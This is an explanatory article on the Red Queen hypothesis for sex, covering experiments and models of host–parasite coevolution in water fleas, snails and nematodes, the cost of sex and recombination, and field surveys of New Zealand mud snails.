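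To find the genes that determine whether spores attach, Bento and colleagues crossed two clones and traced resistance to one *Pasteuria* strain, C19, to a single stretch of DNA. Its two versions were 159,000 and 215,000 DNA letters long, and large parts of each had no counterpart in the other. One version also carried a group of genes, most of them missing from the other, for enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Bento and colleagues consider these genes good candidates for explaining the difference in resistance, but they had not yet tested this by disabling them.

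The team then collected 447 clones from 27 rock pools in Finland. They exposed each clone to fluorescent spores of two strains, C1 and C19, and checked under a microscope whether the spores attached. In one pool, every water flea resisted one strain and was susceptible to the other. Of the 60 clones that resisted C1, 56 carried markers of the first version of the DNA, compared with only one of the 36 that resisted C19. Neither kind of host was better defended overall, and neither strain could infect both kinds, as the matching-alleles model assumes.

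In this pool, sex can produce offspring with a different resistance type from their parents. Resistance to C1 requires only one copy of a dominant allele. If two C1-resistant parents each carry one copy, a quarter of their offspring inherit none and resist C19 instead, which is an advantage when C19 is common. Apart from new mutations, a clone founded by either parent would produce only C1-resistant daughters, and C19 could infect all of them.

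In other pools, some clones resisted both strains because an allele at a neighbouring gene hides the effect of the others. If C1 and C19 were the only strains, such hosts would spread at the expense of the other two kinds, but Bento and colleagues note that no study of this species had found a host that resisted every strain. Bento, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *An alternative route of bacterial infection associated with a novel resistance locus*, later described a strain, P15, that attaches to the hindgut. Its spores attach with varying success, and attachment does not always lead to infection, so a simple match or mismatch does not fully describe infection by P15.

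Meeting the wrong host may also harm parasites less than simple models assume. *The bacterial parasite Pasteuria ramosa is not killed if it fails to infect* tested whether the bacterium could pass through one host alive and have another chance to infect, and found that it survives a failed infection. Less harm corresponds to a smaller t in the worked example, which would make the parasites slower to follow changes in the hosts.

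### Evidence that parasites follow common hosts

Dybdahl and Lively (1998), in *Host-Parasite Coevolution*, followed clones of a New Zealand freshwater snail, *Potamopyrgus antipodarum*, for five years. Each summer they measured how common each clone was in random samples and among snails infected by *Microphallus*, a parasitic worm that sterilises its snail hosts. When one of the four common clones became more or less common from one year to the next, its share of the infections tended to change in the same direction a year later. Changes in the two measures over the same year were not significantly related, so the worms were not simply infecting clones in proportion to their current numbers.

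Five annual samples give at most three such delayed comparisons for each clone, and the clones' shares are not independent, since one can rise only if others fall. In a laboratory experiment that strengthens the case, Dybdahl and Lively exposed snails to the parasite and found that 40 clones that had been rare throughout the five years were significantly harder to infect than the four common ones. Because exposure was controlled, this difference would not be explained by common clones living where the parasite's eggs are plentiful, which might account for heavier infection in the field. A longer record from another snail population, where sexual females live alongside the clones, provides a test of whether common clones later decline.

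Experiments can show more directly that parasites cause the decline. Koskella and Lively (2009), in *Evidence for Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection During Experimental Coevolution of a Freshwater Snail*, kept populations of clonal snails with or without *Microphallus* for six generations. The clone that was most common at the start declined only in the populations with parasites, so poor competitive ability in the laboratory cannot explain its decline. The clone also became more susceptible to the parasites that had coevolved with it.

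Because a single clone started out as the most common, the result might have been partly specific to that clone. Gibson, White and colleagues, in *An experimental test of parasite adaptation to common vs. rare host genotypes*, addressed this by making each of four host genotypes common in some mixtures and rare in others. The hosts were nematode worms, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and the parasite was the bacterium *Serratia marcescens*. In each mixture, one genotype made up 75% or 90% of the worms. After a day's exposure, the researchers took bacteria from worms that had died and used them to infect the next batch. They repeated this for 10 or 20 rounds in 36 separate lines of bacteria, supplying fresh worms from frozen stocks so that only the parasite could evolve.

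On average, the evolved bacteria killed about four percentage points fewer of the rare worms than their ancestor had, and about the same proportion of the common ones, so rarity helped only slightly. In one combination of genotypes, the bacteria became less deadly to both the common and the rare worms. Gibson and colleagues doubt that the average difference would affect fitness much, and it is far smaller than a sexual population would need to offset the disadvantage of producing males. They expect a larger difference if the hosts could evolve too, because coevolution can maintain more variation in the parasites. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that parasites select against common genotypes, but it doesn't show how strong this selection is in natural populations.

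In a 1995 field study of rush skeletonweed, a clonal plant, the most common clone in 13 of 16 populations was either the only one infected by a rust fungus or one of just two. The pattern recurred in populations with different clones, which makes it harder to attribute to chance than a result from a single population.

### Parasites from the past and the future

If hosts and parasites adapt to each other in cycles, a parasite's success should depend on when its hosts lived. In the worked example, A hosts are rarest in generation 12. Parasites from six generations earlier would infect 22% of that generation's hosts, because most of those parasites match A. Parasites from the same generation would infect 58%, and parasites from six generations later would infect 85%. Parasites from later still would infect fewer, because those matching A would have begun to increase again as A recovered. In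 an arms race, by contrast, later parasites would keep getting better at infecting earlier hosts.

Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007), in *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, made this comparison with real organisms. The water flea *Daphnia magna* and its parasite *Pasteuria ramosa* leave dormant stages in mud. The team took two cores from a shallow Belgian pond and cut them into slices two centimetres thick, each covering two to four years. The oldest slices were roughly 29 to 39 years old. The team hatched water fleas and revived parasites from each slice, then exposed the water fleas to parasites from the slice below, the same slice and the slice above.

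Parasites from the same slice infected 65% of the water fleas on average, compared with 55% for those from the earlier slice and 57% for those from the later one. Parasites from the same slice did better than earlier ones at 10 of the 13 depths the team could compare, and better than later ones at 11. An arms race alone does not easily explain why later parasites did worse, since parasites that had merely improved should have kept their ability to infect older hosts.

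The worked cycle predicts that parasites from slightly later will be the most infectious, but in the experiment those from the same slice of mud were. Decaestecker and colleagues' own matching-alleles model gave the same prediction as the worked cycle when they compared single generations. However, each slice of mud mixes perhaps 10 to 20 generations of water fleas. When they averaged the model's results over 11 generations, parasites from the same period became the most infectious, as in the experiment. When they averaged over longer periods, the pattern faded. The model's agreement with the data therefore depends on how many generations a slice contains, which the team could only estimate.

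The effect was statistically clear in the first core, where the researchers had three parasite samples per slice. In the second core, they had only one sample per slice and found no significant overall effect, though the results differed greatly between depths. They suspect that differences between individual parasite samples obscured the pattern. An earlier study that compared parasites one year apart at another location found no evidence of coevolution.

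Over the decades recorded in the sediment, the parasites did not become better at infecting water fleas of their own time, which is what the fluctuating mode predicts. But there was some escalation as well, because newer parasites produced more spores in each infected animal and reduced its reproduction more. Infectivity may thus have fluctuated while virulence increased. This combination helps the Red Queen hypothesis because greater virulence strengthens selection against genotypes that parasites can infect.

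### When the common genotype is not the most infected

Gibson and colleagues point out that in natural populations, the relationship between a genotype's frequency and its infection can change over time because parasites adapt after a delay. In the worked example, the common host type has more infection than the rare one in generation 2 but less in generation 8. A single survey that finds the most common genotype lightly infected therefore does not refute the Red Queen hypothesis, since that genotype may have become common only recently. The hypothesis predicts that infection in that genotype will later rise, which repeated samples can test.

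Lively and colleagues examined a related problem in comparing whole populations. If parasites maintain variety, one might expect host populations to be more varied where infection is more common. They simulated 20 populations for 2,100 generations. Each population had up to nine clones that differed in fecundity, and only parasites kept the most fecund clone from eliminating the rest. They repeated the simulation, varying the share of an infected host's offspring lost to parasites from 10% to 90%.

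With weak parasites, the most fecund clone took over, and infection was common because most hosts were alike. Stronger parasites held that clone back and preserved more of the others. Infection then became less common because a parasite's spores reached fewer hosts that they matched. With the most harmful parasites, the clones' shares of the population swung so widely that diversity was often low when sampled. As a result, infection and diversity had a clear positive correlation only for some parasites of intermediate harmfulness. In other cases the correlation was weak or negative, although parasites were the only force maintaining diversity.

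In these simulations the most common clones tended to be the most infected. They were common because they were the most fecund when healthy, and heavily infected because the local parasites had adapted to them. A biologist could mistake this pattern for a trade-off between resistance and fecundity, which the model did not include. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by testing the clones against parasites from another population. If local adaptation is the cause, those parasites, being adapted to different clones, would not infect the common clones more than the others.

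Movement of hosts and parasites within a habitat can also obscure selection by parasites against common genotypes. *Environmental variation causes different (co) evolutionary routes to the same adaptive destination* describes an experiment in which researchers mixed the water in some ponds and left others undisturbed. In the undisturbed ponds, the parasites' infectivity increased most over the season on the host genotypes that were most common at the end of the season. In the mixed ponds, it increased most on genotypes of intermediate frequency.

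Sampling over time avoids some of these difficulties, provided that researchers also test what caused the changes. *A Two-Locus System with Strong Epistasis Underlies Rapid Parasite-Mediated Evolution of Host Resistance* tracked resistance types in a wild *Daphnia magna* population and used experiments to show that the locally dominant *Pasteuria* strain played a major part in changing their frequencies. This is strong evidence of selection by parasites, but a rise in resistance alone could still be one step in an arms race. Researchers could show that the selection depended on frequency only if the newly common type later declined as parasites adapted to it.

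## When coevolving parasites favour sex in theory

Sex may disappear even if parasites select against common genotypes. Theorists have studied two kinds of competition. In one, a sexual population competes with a clone that makes no males. In the other, all hosts belong to one interbreeding population, and an allele that causes slightly more sex or recombination competes with an allele that causes less. Parasites that hold back a clone do not necessarily help the allele for more sex or recombination, which spreads only if offspring with reshuffled genes do better than those without.

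### How much harm parasites must do

The break-even condition for competition with a clone, 1 − vC = ½(1 − vS), rearranges to v(2C − S) = 1, where v is the share of her offspring that an infected female loses, and C and S are the infected shares of clonal and sexual females. Suppose infection kills or sterilises every infected female, so v is 1, and 20% of sexual females carry the parasite. Sex then breaks even if 60% of clonal females carry it. Sexual females have 80% of the offspring they would have had without parasites and clonal females have 40%, which cancels the clone's twofold advantage.

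| Share of offspring an infected female loses (v) | Clonal infection needed if no sexual females are infected | If 20% are | If 40% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 62.5% | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 93% | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 100% | Impossible | Impossible |

When virulence is below 0.5, no difference in infection is large enough to favour sex. Lively (2009), in *The maintenance of sex*, writes that earlier computer simulations also suggest parasites favour sex only if they are common and kill or sterilise infected hosts before those hosts reproduce. Stoy and Gibson (2018), in *Bloody-Minded Parasites and Sex*, describe this as a problem for the hypothesis, because many parasites are much milder.

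The minimum virulence is lower if clones have a smaller growth advantage. If a healthy clone grows k times as fast as the sexual population, v must be at least 1 − 1/k. This minimum is one third for a clone that grows 1.5 times as fast and one sixth for one that grows 1.2 times as fast.

The calculation also assumes that infection harms sexual and clonal females equally, that sex has no other benefit, and that infection and virulence stay constant. The last assumption matters a great deal because a lineage's long-term growth depends on its geometric mean fitness. Suppose that v is 0.9 and that 20% of sexual females are infected in every generation. If 52.5% of clonal females are infected in every generation, the clone grows by 29% per generation relative to the sexual population. If clonal infection instead alternates between 10% and 95%, which has the same average, the clone's relative size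 more than doubles in the good generation but falls to 35% of its previous value in the bad one, so it shrinks by about a fifth over the two generations.

Changes in virulence can have a similar effect. Stoy and Gibson simulated mixed populations of sexual and clonal hosts whose parasites varied in virulence over time. Sexual hosts could outcompete clonal ones even when average virulence was low, as long as it was occasionally high. Suppose 90% of clonal females and 20% of sexual females are infected. At a constant virulence of 0.4, the clone grows by 39% per generation relative to the sexual population. If virulence is 0.1 for two generations and 1 in the third, the average is still 0.4, but the clone shrinks by 14% relative to the sexual population over the three generations. A biologist who measured virulence only in the mild generations would conclude that the parasites could not protect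 sex.

Several mild parasites could also together offset the twofold cost of sex, even if none could alone. If a parasite with a virulence of 0.4 infects 90% of clonal females and 20% of sexual ones, sexual females keep 1.44 times as large a share of their offspring as clonal females do. If two such parasites infect hosts independently and their effects multiply, the ratio rises to 2.07, just enough to offset a twofold cost. However, both parasites must be adapted to the clone at the same time. If one is adapted to other hosts instead, the total effect is smaller.

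### Crowding can make parasites more harmful

Most models treat virulence as fixed. Lively made it depend on crowding, because hosts that are short of food may suffer more from infection. This matters for sex because a clone can reach higher numbers than a sexual population on the same resources.

Suppose females of an annual species could each have four offspring in an empty habitat, and crowding steadily reduces this number. A sexual population stops growing when females average two offspring, enough to replace themselves and their mates, but a clone keeps growing until its females average one. With Lively's values for the effect of crowding, the sexual population settles at 20,000 and the clone at 30,000.

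A spreading clone therefore makes the habitat more crowded. In Lively's simulations, infection made a female more sensitive to crowding but did not change the number of offspring she could have in an empty habitat. With the mildest parasite, his formula gives a virulence of 0.45 in a population of 15,000 and 0.80 in a population of 20,000.

With this parasite, virulence was about 0.4 before the clone arrived, too low to offset the twofold cost of sex. The clone then spread rapidly, and virulence and the frequency of infection rose sharply. The clone stopped spreading, and sexual and clonal hosts coexisted. With a more harmful parasite, the clone rose and fell repeatedly. With the most harmful one, virulence approached complete sterilisation and the clone went extinct.

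Finding mild and uncommon parasites in a sexual population is therefore weak evidence against the Red Queen hypothesis, since the same parasites might become harmful once a clone invaded. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute with field surveys, but biologists could test Lively's version by measuring virulence at different densities. They could also check whether clonal populations become denser than sexual ones when each lives alone on the same resources.

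Lively obtained similar results when he changed the number of alleles and when he gave hosts two copies of each gene. But he always assumed that births fall linearly as crowding increases, which can cause wild swings in population size. In one run without harmful parasites, a clone with a high birth rate replaced the sexual population, fluctuated chaotically and went extinct, after which sexual migrants recolonised the habitat. Sexual populations were more stable because producing males slowed their growth.

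### One clone or many

Lively's simulations also included only one clone at a time. He expects the advantage of sex to shrink as clones become more diverse. This is the most serious objection to the Red Queen hypothesis as an explanation for why sexual populations survive.

Suppose that infection kills every infected host before it reproduces, and that the infected share of each genotype equals its share of the population. If one clone makes up 60% of hosts and two sexual genotypes make up 20% each, the clone loses 60% of its members and the sexual hosts lose 20%. This difference exactly cancels the clone's twofold reproductive advantage. If three different clones instead make up 20% of hosts each, every clone loses only 20% of its members, the same share as the sexual hosts, and the clones together double relative to the sexual population in every generation. The parasites still select against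 common genotypes, but the clones are no longer more common than the sexual genotypes.

Hamilton's 1980 models partly answer this objection. In them, a sexual species could do better in the long run than any mixture of clones, because sex can recreate a genotype that parasites have made rare. *The Ecological Hypotheses* notes that Jaenike stressed this recycling in 1978. In his view, sex helps by producing rare genotypes, whether or not they are new. Hamilton, Axelrod and Tanese put a similar idea at the centre of their theory in 1990. They argued that sex stores alleles that are harmful now but may become useful again, and keeps putting them into new combinations.

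For example, if alleles a and b each occur in 10% of 10,000 hosts with one copy of each gene, and the two combine at random, about 100 hosts carry both. If parasites kill every host that carries both, a mixture of clones lacks the combination until a mutation restores it. In a sexual population, hosts with only a can mate with hosts with only b. If the genes are inherited independently, about 40 of the next 10,000 offspring carry both alleles.

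This advantage matters only if parasites reduce genotypes to very low numbers. Under milder selection, the rare clones in a mixture survive and can increase again once the parasites that match them decline.

Another reply is that clones may not accumulate. If a new clone appears every 200 generations and lasts 50, the population contains a clone about a quarter of the time. If one appears every five generations and lasts as long, the population contains about ten on average. The objection therefore depends on how often sexual females start new clones and how long each clone lasts.

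Parasites can shorten a clone's life even when they do not eliminate it. Howard and Lively argued in 1994 that parasites and Muller's ratchet could work together, since a clone that parasites keep reducing to small numbers is more likely to lose its mutation-free members by chance. With the mutation rate and damage from the earlier ratchet example, a clone of 100,000 has about 670 mutation-free members. If parasites reduce the clone to 500, regardless of which mutations its members carry, about three mutation-free members remain, and chance could easily eliminate them. Parasites would then delay the clone's takeover long enough for accumulating mutations to eliminate it, which the ratchet alone would do too slowly to protect sex.

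Diverse clones may also adapt more slowly. *The maintenance of sex: Ronald Fisher meets the Red Queen* (2013) revives Fisher's argument that a clonal population loses helpful mutations when a fitter clone replaces the one in which they arose. The more different clones a population contains, the more likely a helpful mutation is to arise in one that will be replaced. This could reduce the long-term advantage of clonal diversity, but a diverse set of clones could still double in the meantime.

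### Why reshuffling can help or harm

The plant biologist Donald Levin connected parasites with recombination before Hamilton and Jaenike did. He proposed in 1975 that pathogens and plant-eating animals keep evolving to track their hosts, and so keep plant genomes from "congealing" by selecting for recombination. Theorists test such ideas with modifiers, alleles that change how often their carriers have sex or recombine but have no other effect on fitness.

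Otto explains that early models of genes that modify recombination dealt with populations that selection had already brought to equilibrium, and that only alleles for less recombination spread in these models. She compares the problem to a poker game. Players with winning hands would not want to swap cards at random, because their cards already work well together, but they might swap if the rules kept changing.

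In genetic terms, selection creates linkage disequilibrium, which means that certain alleles occur together more or less often than chance predicts. Suppose that each host has either A or a at one gene and either B or b at another, and that each allele has a frequency of 50%. If the alleles combined at random, the four genotypes AB, Ab, aB and ab would each make up 25% of hosts. If parasites have been attacking AB and ab, those two might make up only 10% each, and Ab and aB 40% each. The usual measure of linkage disequilibrium is

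D = f(AB) f(ab) − f(Ab) f(aB)

where f is the frequency of each genotype. It is zero when alleles combine at random and −0.15 in this example. In a randomly mating population, recombination at rate r multiplies D by 1 − r in each generation. Genes that are inherited independently have an r of one half, so a single round of sex halves D to −0.075. Ab and aB fall to 32.5% each, and AB and ab rise to 17.5% each.

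Whether this is an improvement depends on which parasites the offspring meet. Suppose that genotypes under attack have a fitness of 0.6 and the others have a fitness of 1. If the parasites still attack AB and ab, reshuffling lowers the offspring's average fitness from 0.92 to 0.86. If they have switched to Ab and aB, it raises the average from 0.68 to 0.74. Changing parasites therefore favour recombination only if they reverse which allele combinations are good, and do so before selection has rebuilt the associations in the new direction.

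The reversals must also be fast. Otto reports that, in models of hosts with one copy of each gene, high recombination rates evolve only if selection on gene combinations reverses direction every two to five generations. Slower cycles can favour low recombination rates. The cycle in the matching-alleles example above took about 25 generations, which is too slow, although the example followed only one gene. More virulent and faster-evolving parasites can shorten the cycle.

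### Why parasites often select against sex

Otto and Nuismer (2004), in *Species interactions and the evolution of sex*, found that coevolution often fails to favour sex even when the cost of producing males is ignored. They argued that earlier studies supporting the Red Queen hypothesis had examined only a narrow range of conditions. They modelled a wide variety of interactions between species and found that these "typically select against sex". They concluded that the Red Queen favours sex in some circumstances but cannot by itself explain why sex is so common.

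The reason involves epistasis, in which the combined effect of two alleles differs from what their separate effects would predict. Agrawal (2006), in *Similarity Selection and the Evolution of Sex*, explains that recombination spreads in a large, randomly mating population only if epistasis is weak and negative, meaning that two helpful alleles together help slightly less than expected. Selection then tends to leave good alleles in different individuals, and recombination can bring them together. If epistasis is negative but strong, the immediate harm from breaking up good combinations outweighs the later benefit. Otto and Nuismer found that parasites usually produce epistasis that is too strong.

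The matching-alleles model shows how this happens. Suppose that most parasites match AB, and that infection halves a host's fitness. Hosts with aB or Ab escape these parasites, so they are twice as fit as AB hosts. Hosts with ab are also only twice as fit, because one mismatch already provides complete protection. If the effects of the two mismatches multiplied, ab hosts would be four times as fit.

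Selection maintains high rates of recombination only when the interaction between genes falls within a narrow range. Otto gives a calculation for directional selection, in which the same alleles stay beneficial, again for organisms with one copy of each gene. Suppose two harmful alleles each reduce fitness by 10%. If they acted independently, an individual with both would have a fitness of 81%. Even without the cost of males, which the calculation leaves out, selection maintains high rates of recombination between the two genes only if that individual's actual fitness is between about 78% and 81%.

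Parasites and directional selection may also act on the same population, as Hodgson and Otto modelled in 2012. Together they might favour recombination, for example when a steadily beneficial allele is trapped in a genotype that parasites are attacking. Recombination can move the allele into a genotype that parasites are not attacking, and a modifier that causes the recombination can then spread with it. The size of this effect depends on how often beneficial alleles arise and how long parasites keep attacking the same genotype.

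Parasites could still favour sex in some hosts despite Otto and Nuismer's result. Such mathematical analyses usually assume that selection is weak compared with recombination. Agrawal notes that they do not apply to the very rapid fluctuations that highly virulent parasites can cause, which are the conditions most likely to favour sex. He also reports that studies including Otto and Nuismer's found that parasites sometimes select for more genetic mixing, for instance when infection requires matching alleles and virulence is high.

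Even those cases may overstate the benefit for animals and plants, because hosts in the models had only one copy of each gene. Most animals and many plants have two, and sex reshuffles these as well. In simulations with two copies, highly virulent parasites and matching alleles, Agrawal found that an allele for more recombination spread but an allele for more sexual reproduction declined. Reshuffling between genes was beneficial, but separating the two copies of each gene did more harm than good.

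### Parasites caught from the mother

Most of these models assume that hosts meet parasites at random. Agrawal argued that this assumption is unrealistic and largely explains why parasites seem to select against sex. An infected mother can pass parasites directly to her eggs or young, and even offspring that leave her are likely to spend time near places where she has been. Her parasites have already infected her genotype, so a daughter with the same genotype is more likely to catch them than a daughter with a different one. Agrawal called this disadvantage of resembling one's mother "similarity selection".

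In his model, each host meets an average of λ parasites from the whole population and φλ from its mother, where φ is usually much less than 1. Ordinary selection on a host's own genotype is proportional to λ. Similarity selection is proportional to φλ², because the mother must first catch a parasite and her offspring must then catch it from her.

Similarity selection can be much weaker than ordinary selection, but it is unusually effective at spreading an allele for sex because offspring inherit their genes from their mother, which makes the association between her alleles and theirs strong. Ordinary selection usually creates only weak associations between alleles within an individual. Suppose ordinary selection has a strength of 0.1 and acts on an association of 0.1, while similarity selection has a strength of 0.01 and acts on an association close to 1. Both products are about 0.01, so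 the two affect the allele for sex about equally.

Agrawal then simulated hosts and parasites with two genes that determined infection. When hosts met parasites at random, an allele for more sex declined. When they were somewhat more likely to meet their mother's parasites, it often spread. The allele spread in 90% of runs in one version, where hosts reproduced sexually half of the time, virulence was 0.2, and hosts met one parasite from their mother for every ten from the wider population. Some versions needed a stronger bias towards the mother's parasites for the allele to spread. The gene-for-gene version needed very little, even though being rare otherwise gives a genotype little protection from parasites in that model.

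Agrawal found that mild parasites are the most likely to favour sex, because severely infected mothers have few offspring to infect, whereas the break-even condition requires a virulence of at least 0.5 to offset a twofold cost. Both results can be correct, because Agrawal's simulations included no cost of males. They show whether parasites select for or against sex, while the break-even condition shows whether that selection is strong enough to stop a clone. A mild parasite that offspring catch from their mothers could favour sex without coming close to offsetting the twofold cost, and Agrawal considers it unlikely that parasites can fully offset it.

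Similarity selection should matter most where parasites pass directly from mothers to offspring, and very little where young hosts disperse widely before they meet parasites. Biologists could test this by comparing species. Agrawal also found that an allele for more sex spreads less readily where sex is rare. Similarity selection may therefore better explain how sex persists in a species where it is already common than how it first became common.

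### What damps the cycles

Except under similarity selection, parasites favour sex only if the cycles continue, and the cycles depend on a delay between a change in the hosts and the parasites' response. Anything that shortens this delay or slows the cycles therefore weakens the advantage of sex.

The same logic may apply to enemies other than parasites. *Eco-evolutionary cycles in a matching type predator-prey interaction* (2026) models matching between predators and prey. Another candidate is cancer that spreads between individuals, as it does in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues proposed that such cancers might have driven the early evolution of sex in multicellular organisms, because genetically varied offspring would more easily recognise another individual's cancer cells as foreign.

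Aubier, Galipaud and colleagues (2020) tested this proposal with a model in *Transmissible cancers and the evolution of sex under the Red Queen hypothesis*. Unlike other parasites, new cancers keep arising from the hosts' own tissues. If one host genotype becomes common, most new cancers immediately match it. This shortens the delay on which the cycles depend, and if enough of the cancers are new, the cycles stop.

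Aubier and colleagues calculated the limit for a simple version with one recognition gene. Let s be the fitness a host loses when a matching cancer infects it, and t the fitness a cancer loses when it meets a host it does not match. The cycles continue only if the share of cancers that come newly from hosts is less than

st / [(2 − s)(2 − t) + st]

If s is 0.5 and t is 0.8, the limit is about 18%. In the main version of the model, which had two recognition genes, the same values produced lasting cycles when no cancers were new, but not when 10% were new. The researchers then modelled how the cancers spread through a population. When hosts rarely produced new cancers, cancer was less common, so selection on the hosts was weak. When hosts produced many new cancers, the delay disappeared. Transmission between unrelated hosts therefore favoured sex only in a narrow range of conditions. Transmission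 from mother to offspring could still favour sex through similarity selection, which does not depend on cycles.

With no new cancers, the model is an ordinary host–parasite model, and sex could often invade. This result looks more favourable than Otto and Nuismer's, but the test was generous. The researchers ran 100 simulations for each set of conditions, tried nine recombination rates, and counted sex as able to invade if it took over in even one run at any of these rates. The hosts had one copy of each gene, and the model included no cost of males.

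Aubier and colleagues also list features of ordinary parasites that damp the cycles. One is that the number of infections changes. Many models assume that every host meets the same number of parasites, however well the parasites are doing. In a real epidemic, parasites become scarcer when few hosts are susceptible, which weakens selection on host genotypes. Overlapping generations can also slow the cycles. If half of the adults survive from one season to the next, each season's offspring replace only half of the population, so a genotype's share cannot change as quickly as it would in an annual species.

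Parasite transmission between relatives, such as mothers and daughters, can have opposite effects on sex. It can favour sex by creating the similarity selection that Agrawal described. But it also lets parasites respond faster to changes among the hosts, which could weaken the cycles that also favour sex.

In small populations, genetic drift (random change in allele frequencies) can also eliminate a rare type and so end the cycle. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), a paper on stabilising competitive systems, cites comparative models suggesting that drift may weaken the cycles without always eliminating them.

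Sex can make drift stronger if only a few males father most of the young. A population of 250 breeding females and 250 breeding males has an effective size of 500, but if only 25 of the males father offspring, the standard formula gives an effective size of about 91. Kawatsu (2015), in *Red Queen dancing in the lek*, simulated 500 sexual hosts and their parasites with varying inequality in mating. When mating success did not depend on health, strong inequality reduced the diversity of the hosts' immunity genes and increased infection. When healthy males were more successful, moderate inequality also increased infection, especially if the parasites had only two generations for each host generation. Unequal mating nevertheless evolved in most of the simulations. Kawatsu's model did not include a competing clone, so it does not show how often the extra infections would cause sexual hosts to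 lose. In the break-even condition, however, these infections raise S and therefore the level of clonal infection that sex requires.

Finally, the cycles may depend on a stable environment. *Temperature Alters Specificity in a Host–Parasite Interaction* (2026) points out that the Red Queen models began with matching alleles, and that these specific matches may not hold when the environment changes. If a warm season changes which hosts a parasite strain can infect, a host genotype that the strain used to infect may become safe from it, even if that genotype is still common. Selection would still fluctuate, but it would no longer depend consistently on how common each genotype was.

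## New Zealand mud snails: sexual and clonal forms side by side

Models of the Red Queen hypothesis rest on assumptions about how much faster clones multiply than sexual females and how many more of them catch parasites. Biologists can measure both where clonal and sexual females compete in the same place, but few species have such mixed populations. The best-known example is *Potamopyrgus antipodarum*, the New Zealand freshwater snail whose clones Dybdahl and Lively followed for five years. Jalinsky, McElroy and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Genome Sequence of Potamopyrgus antipodarum*, argue that species without mixed populations provide only indirect evidence about why sex persists, because competition with clones does not determine whether it survives in them.

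### The snail and its parasite

The snails are 3 to 6 millimetres long and live on rocks and water plants. Sexual snails are male or female and have two sets of chromosomes (diploids). Clonal snails are mostly females with three sets (triploids), though some have more. Sexual females cannot reproduce alone, and clonal females do not go back to reproducing sexually. The two kinds of female look alike, so researchers tell them apart by measuring the DNA in their cell nuclei, since triploids have about 50% more than diploids.

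Clones have arisen from sexual snails many separate times. In most other animals that make this change, the clonal forms begin as hybrids between species, so they differ from their sexual relatives in many ways at once. Jalinsky and colleagues report that hybridisation does not seem to be involved in these snails, so the comparison between sexual and clonal females is fairer.

Several species of trematode, a kind of parasitic flatworm, infect the snails. Studies usually call the most common one in lakes *Microphallus*, but *Invasive freshwater snails form novel microbial relationships* gives its current name, *Atriophallophorus winterbourni*. *Exposure to parasites increases promiscuity in a freshwater snail* describes the worm's life cycle. Ducks and wading birds pass its eggs in their droppings. In an infected snail, the worm sterilises its host and forms larvae enclosed in cysts. The larvae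 take about three months to form in the laboratory. If a bird then eats the snail, the worms mature and produce eggs within several days.

The worm is therefore as virulent as possible to a female infected before she breeds, but less virulent to one that has already had young.

### How much faster clones multiply

Sex had been a puzzle since 1971 because of its proposed twofold cost, but no one had measured that cost directly in any species when Gibson, Delph and Lively (2017) set out to do so in *The two‐fold cost of sex*. Each January from 2012 to 2015, they collected juvenile snails from Lake Alexandrina, on the South Island, and put 800 into each of six outdoor tanks, for a total of 24 tanks over the four years. Using wild snails preserved the lake's mixture of clones, so the result did not depend on one unusually successful clone.

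After about a year, the juveniles had grown up and bred, but their offspring had not yet bred. The researchers sieved the snails by size to separate the generations and estimated the share of clonal snails in each. They wanted to know how the clones would do without parasitic worms, which rarely infect juveniles and could not spread in the tanks without birds. About 10% of the adults had been infected before collection, and the researchers excluded them from the counts.

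Clonal snails rose from 29% of the parents to about 46% of the offspring, a 1.6-fold increase. This is less than double, but a clone with a twofold advantage doubles its share only while it is very rare, so Gibson and colleagues used a formula like the earlier one for a clone's spread, with an unknown cost c in place of the 2.

If the cost of sex, c, is 2, clones that start at 29% reach 45% in one generation, close to the share observed in the tanks. The best estimate of c from all 24 tanks was 2.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.81 to 2.55. A model with a cost of 2 fitted the data about as well, and a model with no cost fitted far worse. The estimate varied little between years.

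Producing males may not account for the whole cost of sex. It would account for nearly all of the cost if half of the sexual females' offspring were male, but 61% of the sexual adults in the tanks were female. If the sex ratio was the same at birth, producing males would explain a cost of only about 1.6, and clonal females must have left about 31% more surviving offspring than sexual females. This is plausible because the average clonal brood contained 21% more embryos.

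The result does not hold for every species. In a review that Gibson and colleagues cite, clonal females matched sexual ones in fecundity or offspring survival in only five of ten cases, and did worse in the rest. The tanks also had less competition and fewer predators than the lake, so the disadvantage of sex may be different in the wild.

If the cost of sex is 2.14, clones multiply 2.14 times as fast as sexual snails and would rise from 29% to about 95% of the population in five generations. Yet about 71% of the juveniles collected from the lake over those four years were sexual, and studies have recorded sexual snails there over 20 years. Something must offset most or all of the clones' advantage. If worms sterilise 10% of sexual females, they would have to sterilise about 58% of clonal females to cancel that advantage, or between 50% and 65% given the uncertainty in the measured cost.

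### Where the males live

The earliest evidence that parasites might provide this offset came from the distribution of male snails. When Lively arrived in New Zealand in the 1980s, the zoologist Mike Winterbourn told him that most populations were entirely female and some contained males, with no obvious pattern to where the males were. Lively (2024) recounts in *Contrasting the Ecological Hypotheses* that he realised he could use the males' distribution to compare three explanations of sex.

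Streams flood and are less stable than lakes, so the lottery model predicts more sexual snails in streams. Competition for food and space should be stronger in lakes, so the tangled bank predicts more sexual snails there. The Red Queen hypothesis predicts more sexual snails wherever parasites are common. Lively expected this last prediction to fail, because in May and Anderson's 1983 model parasites favoured sex only if they killed infected hosts, and most parasites don't.

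In a survey published in 1987, Lively dissected hundreds of snails from each of 29 streams and 22 lakes, and recorded their sex and whether they carried trematodes. Only sexual females produce males, so he used the frequency of males as a measure of sexual reproduction. If half of all sexual snails are male, for example, a population that is 20% male is about 40% sexual. Lakes had more males than streams did, which was evidence against the lottery model. Infection predicted the frequency of males better than habitat type did, which supported the Red Queen hypothesis over the tangled bank.

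The hypothesis predicts more infection where there is more sex, even though sex is supposed to protect against parasites, because exposure to worms differs from place to place. If exposure were the same everywhere, the more sexual populations might be less infected. Clones should replace sexual snails where worms are rare, while sexual snails should persist where worms are common. Sexual snails can therefore be less infected than the clones around them and still live mainly in heavily infected populations.

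Other causes could produce the same correlation. Worms may spread more easily in dense populations, and clones may do best in sparse ones because they do not need to find a mate. Lively therefore measured density in a second survey, published in 1992. The results did not support the idea that a shortage of mates explained where clones lived, and males were again more common where infection was more common.

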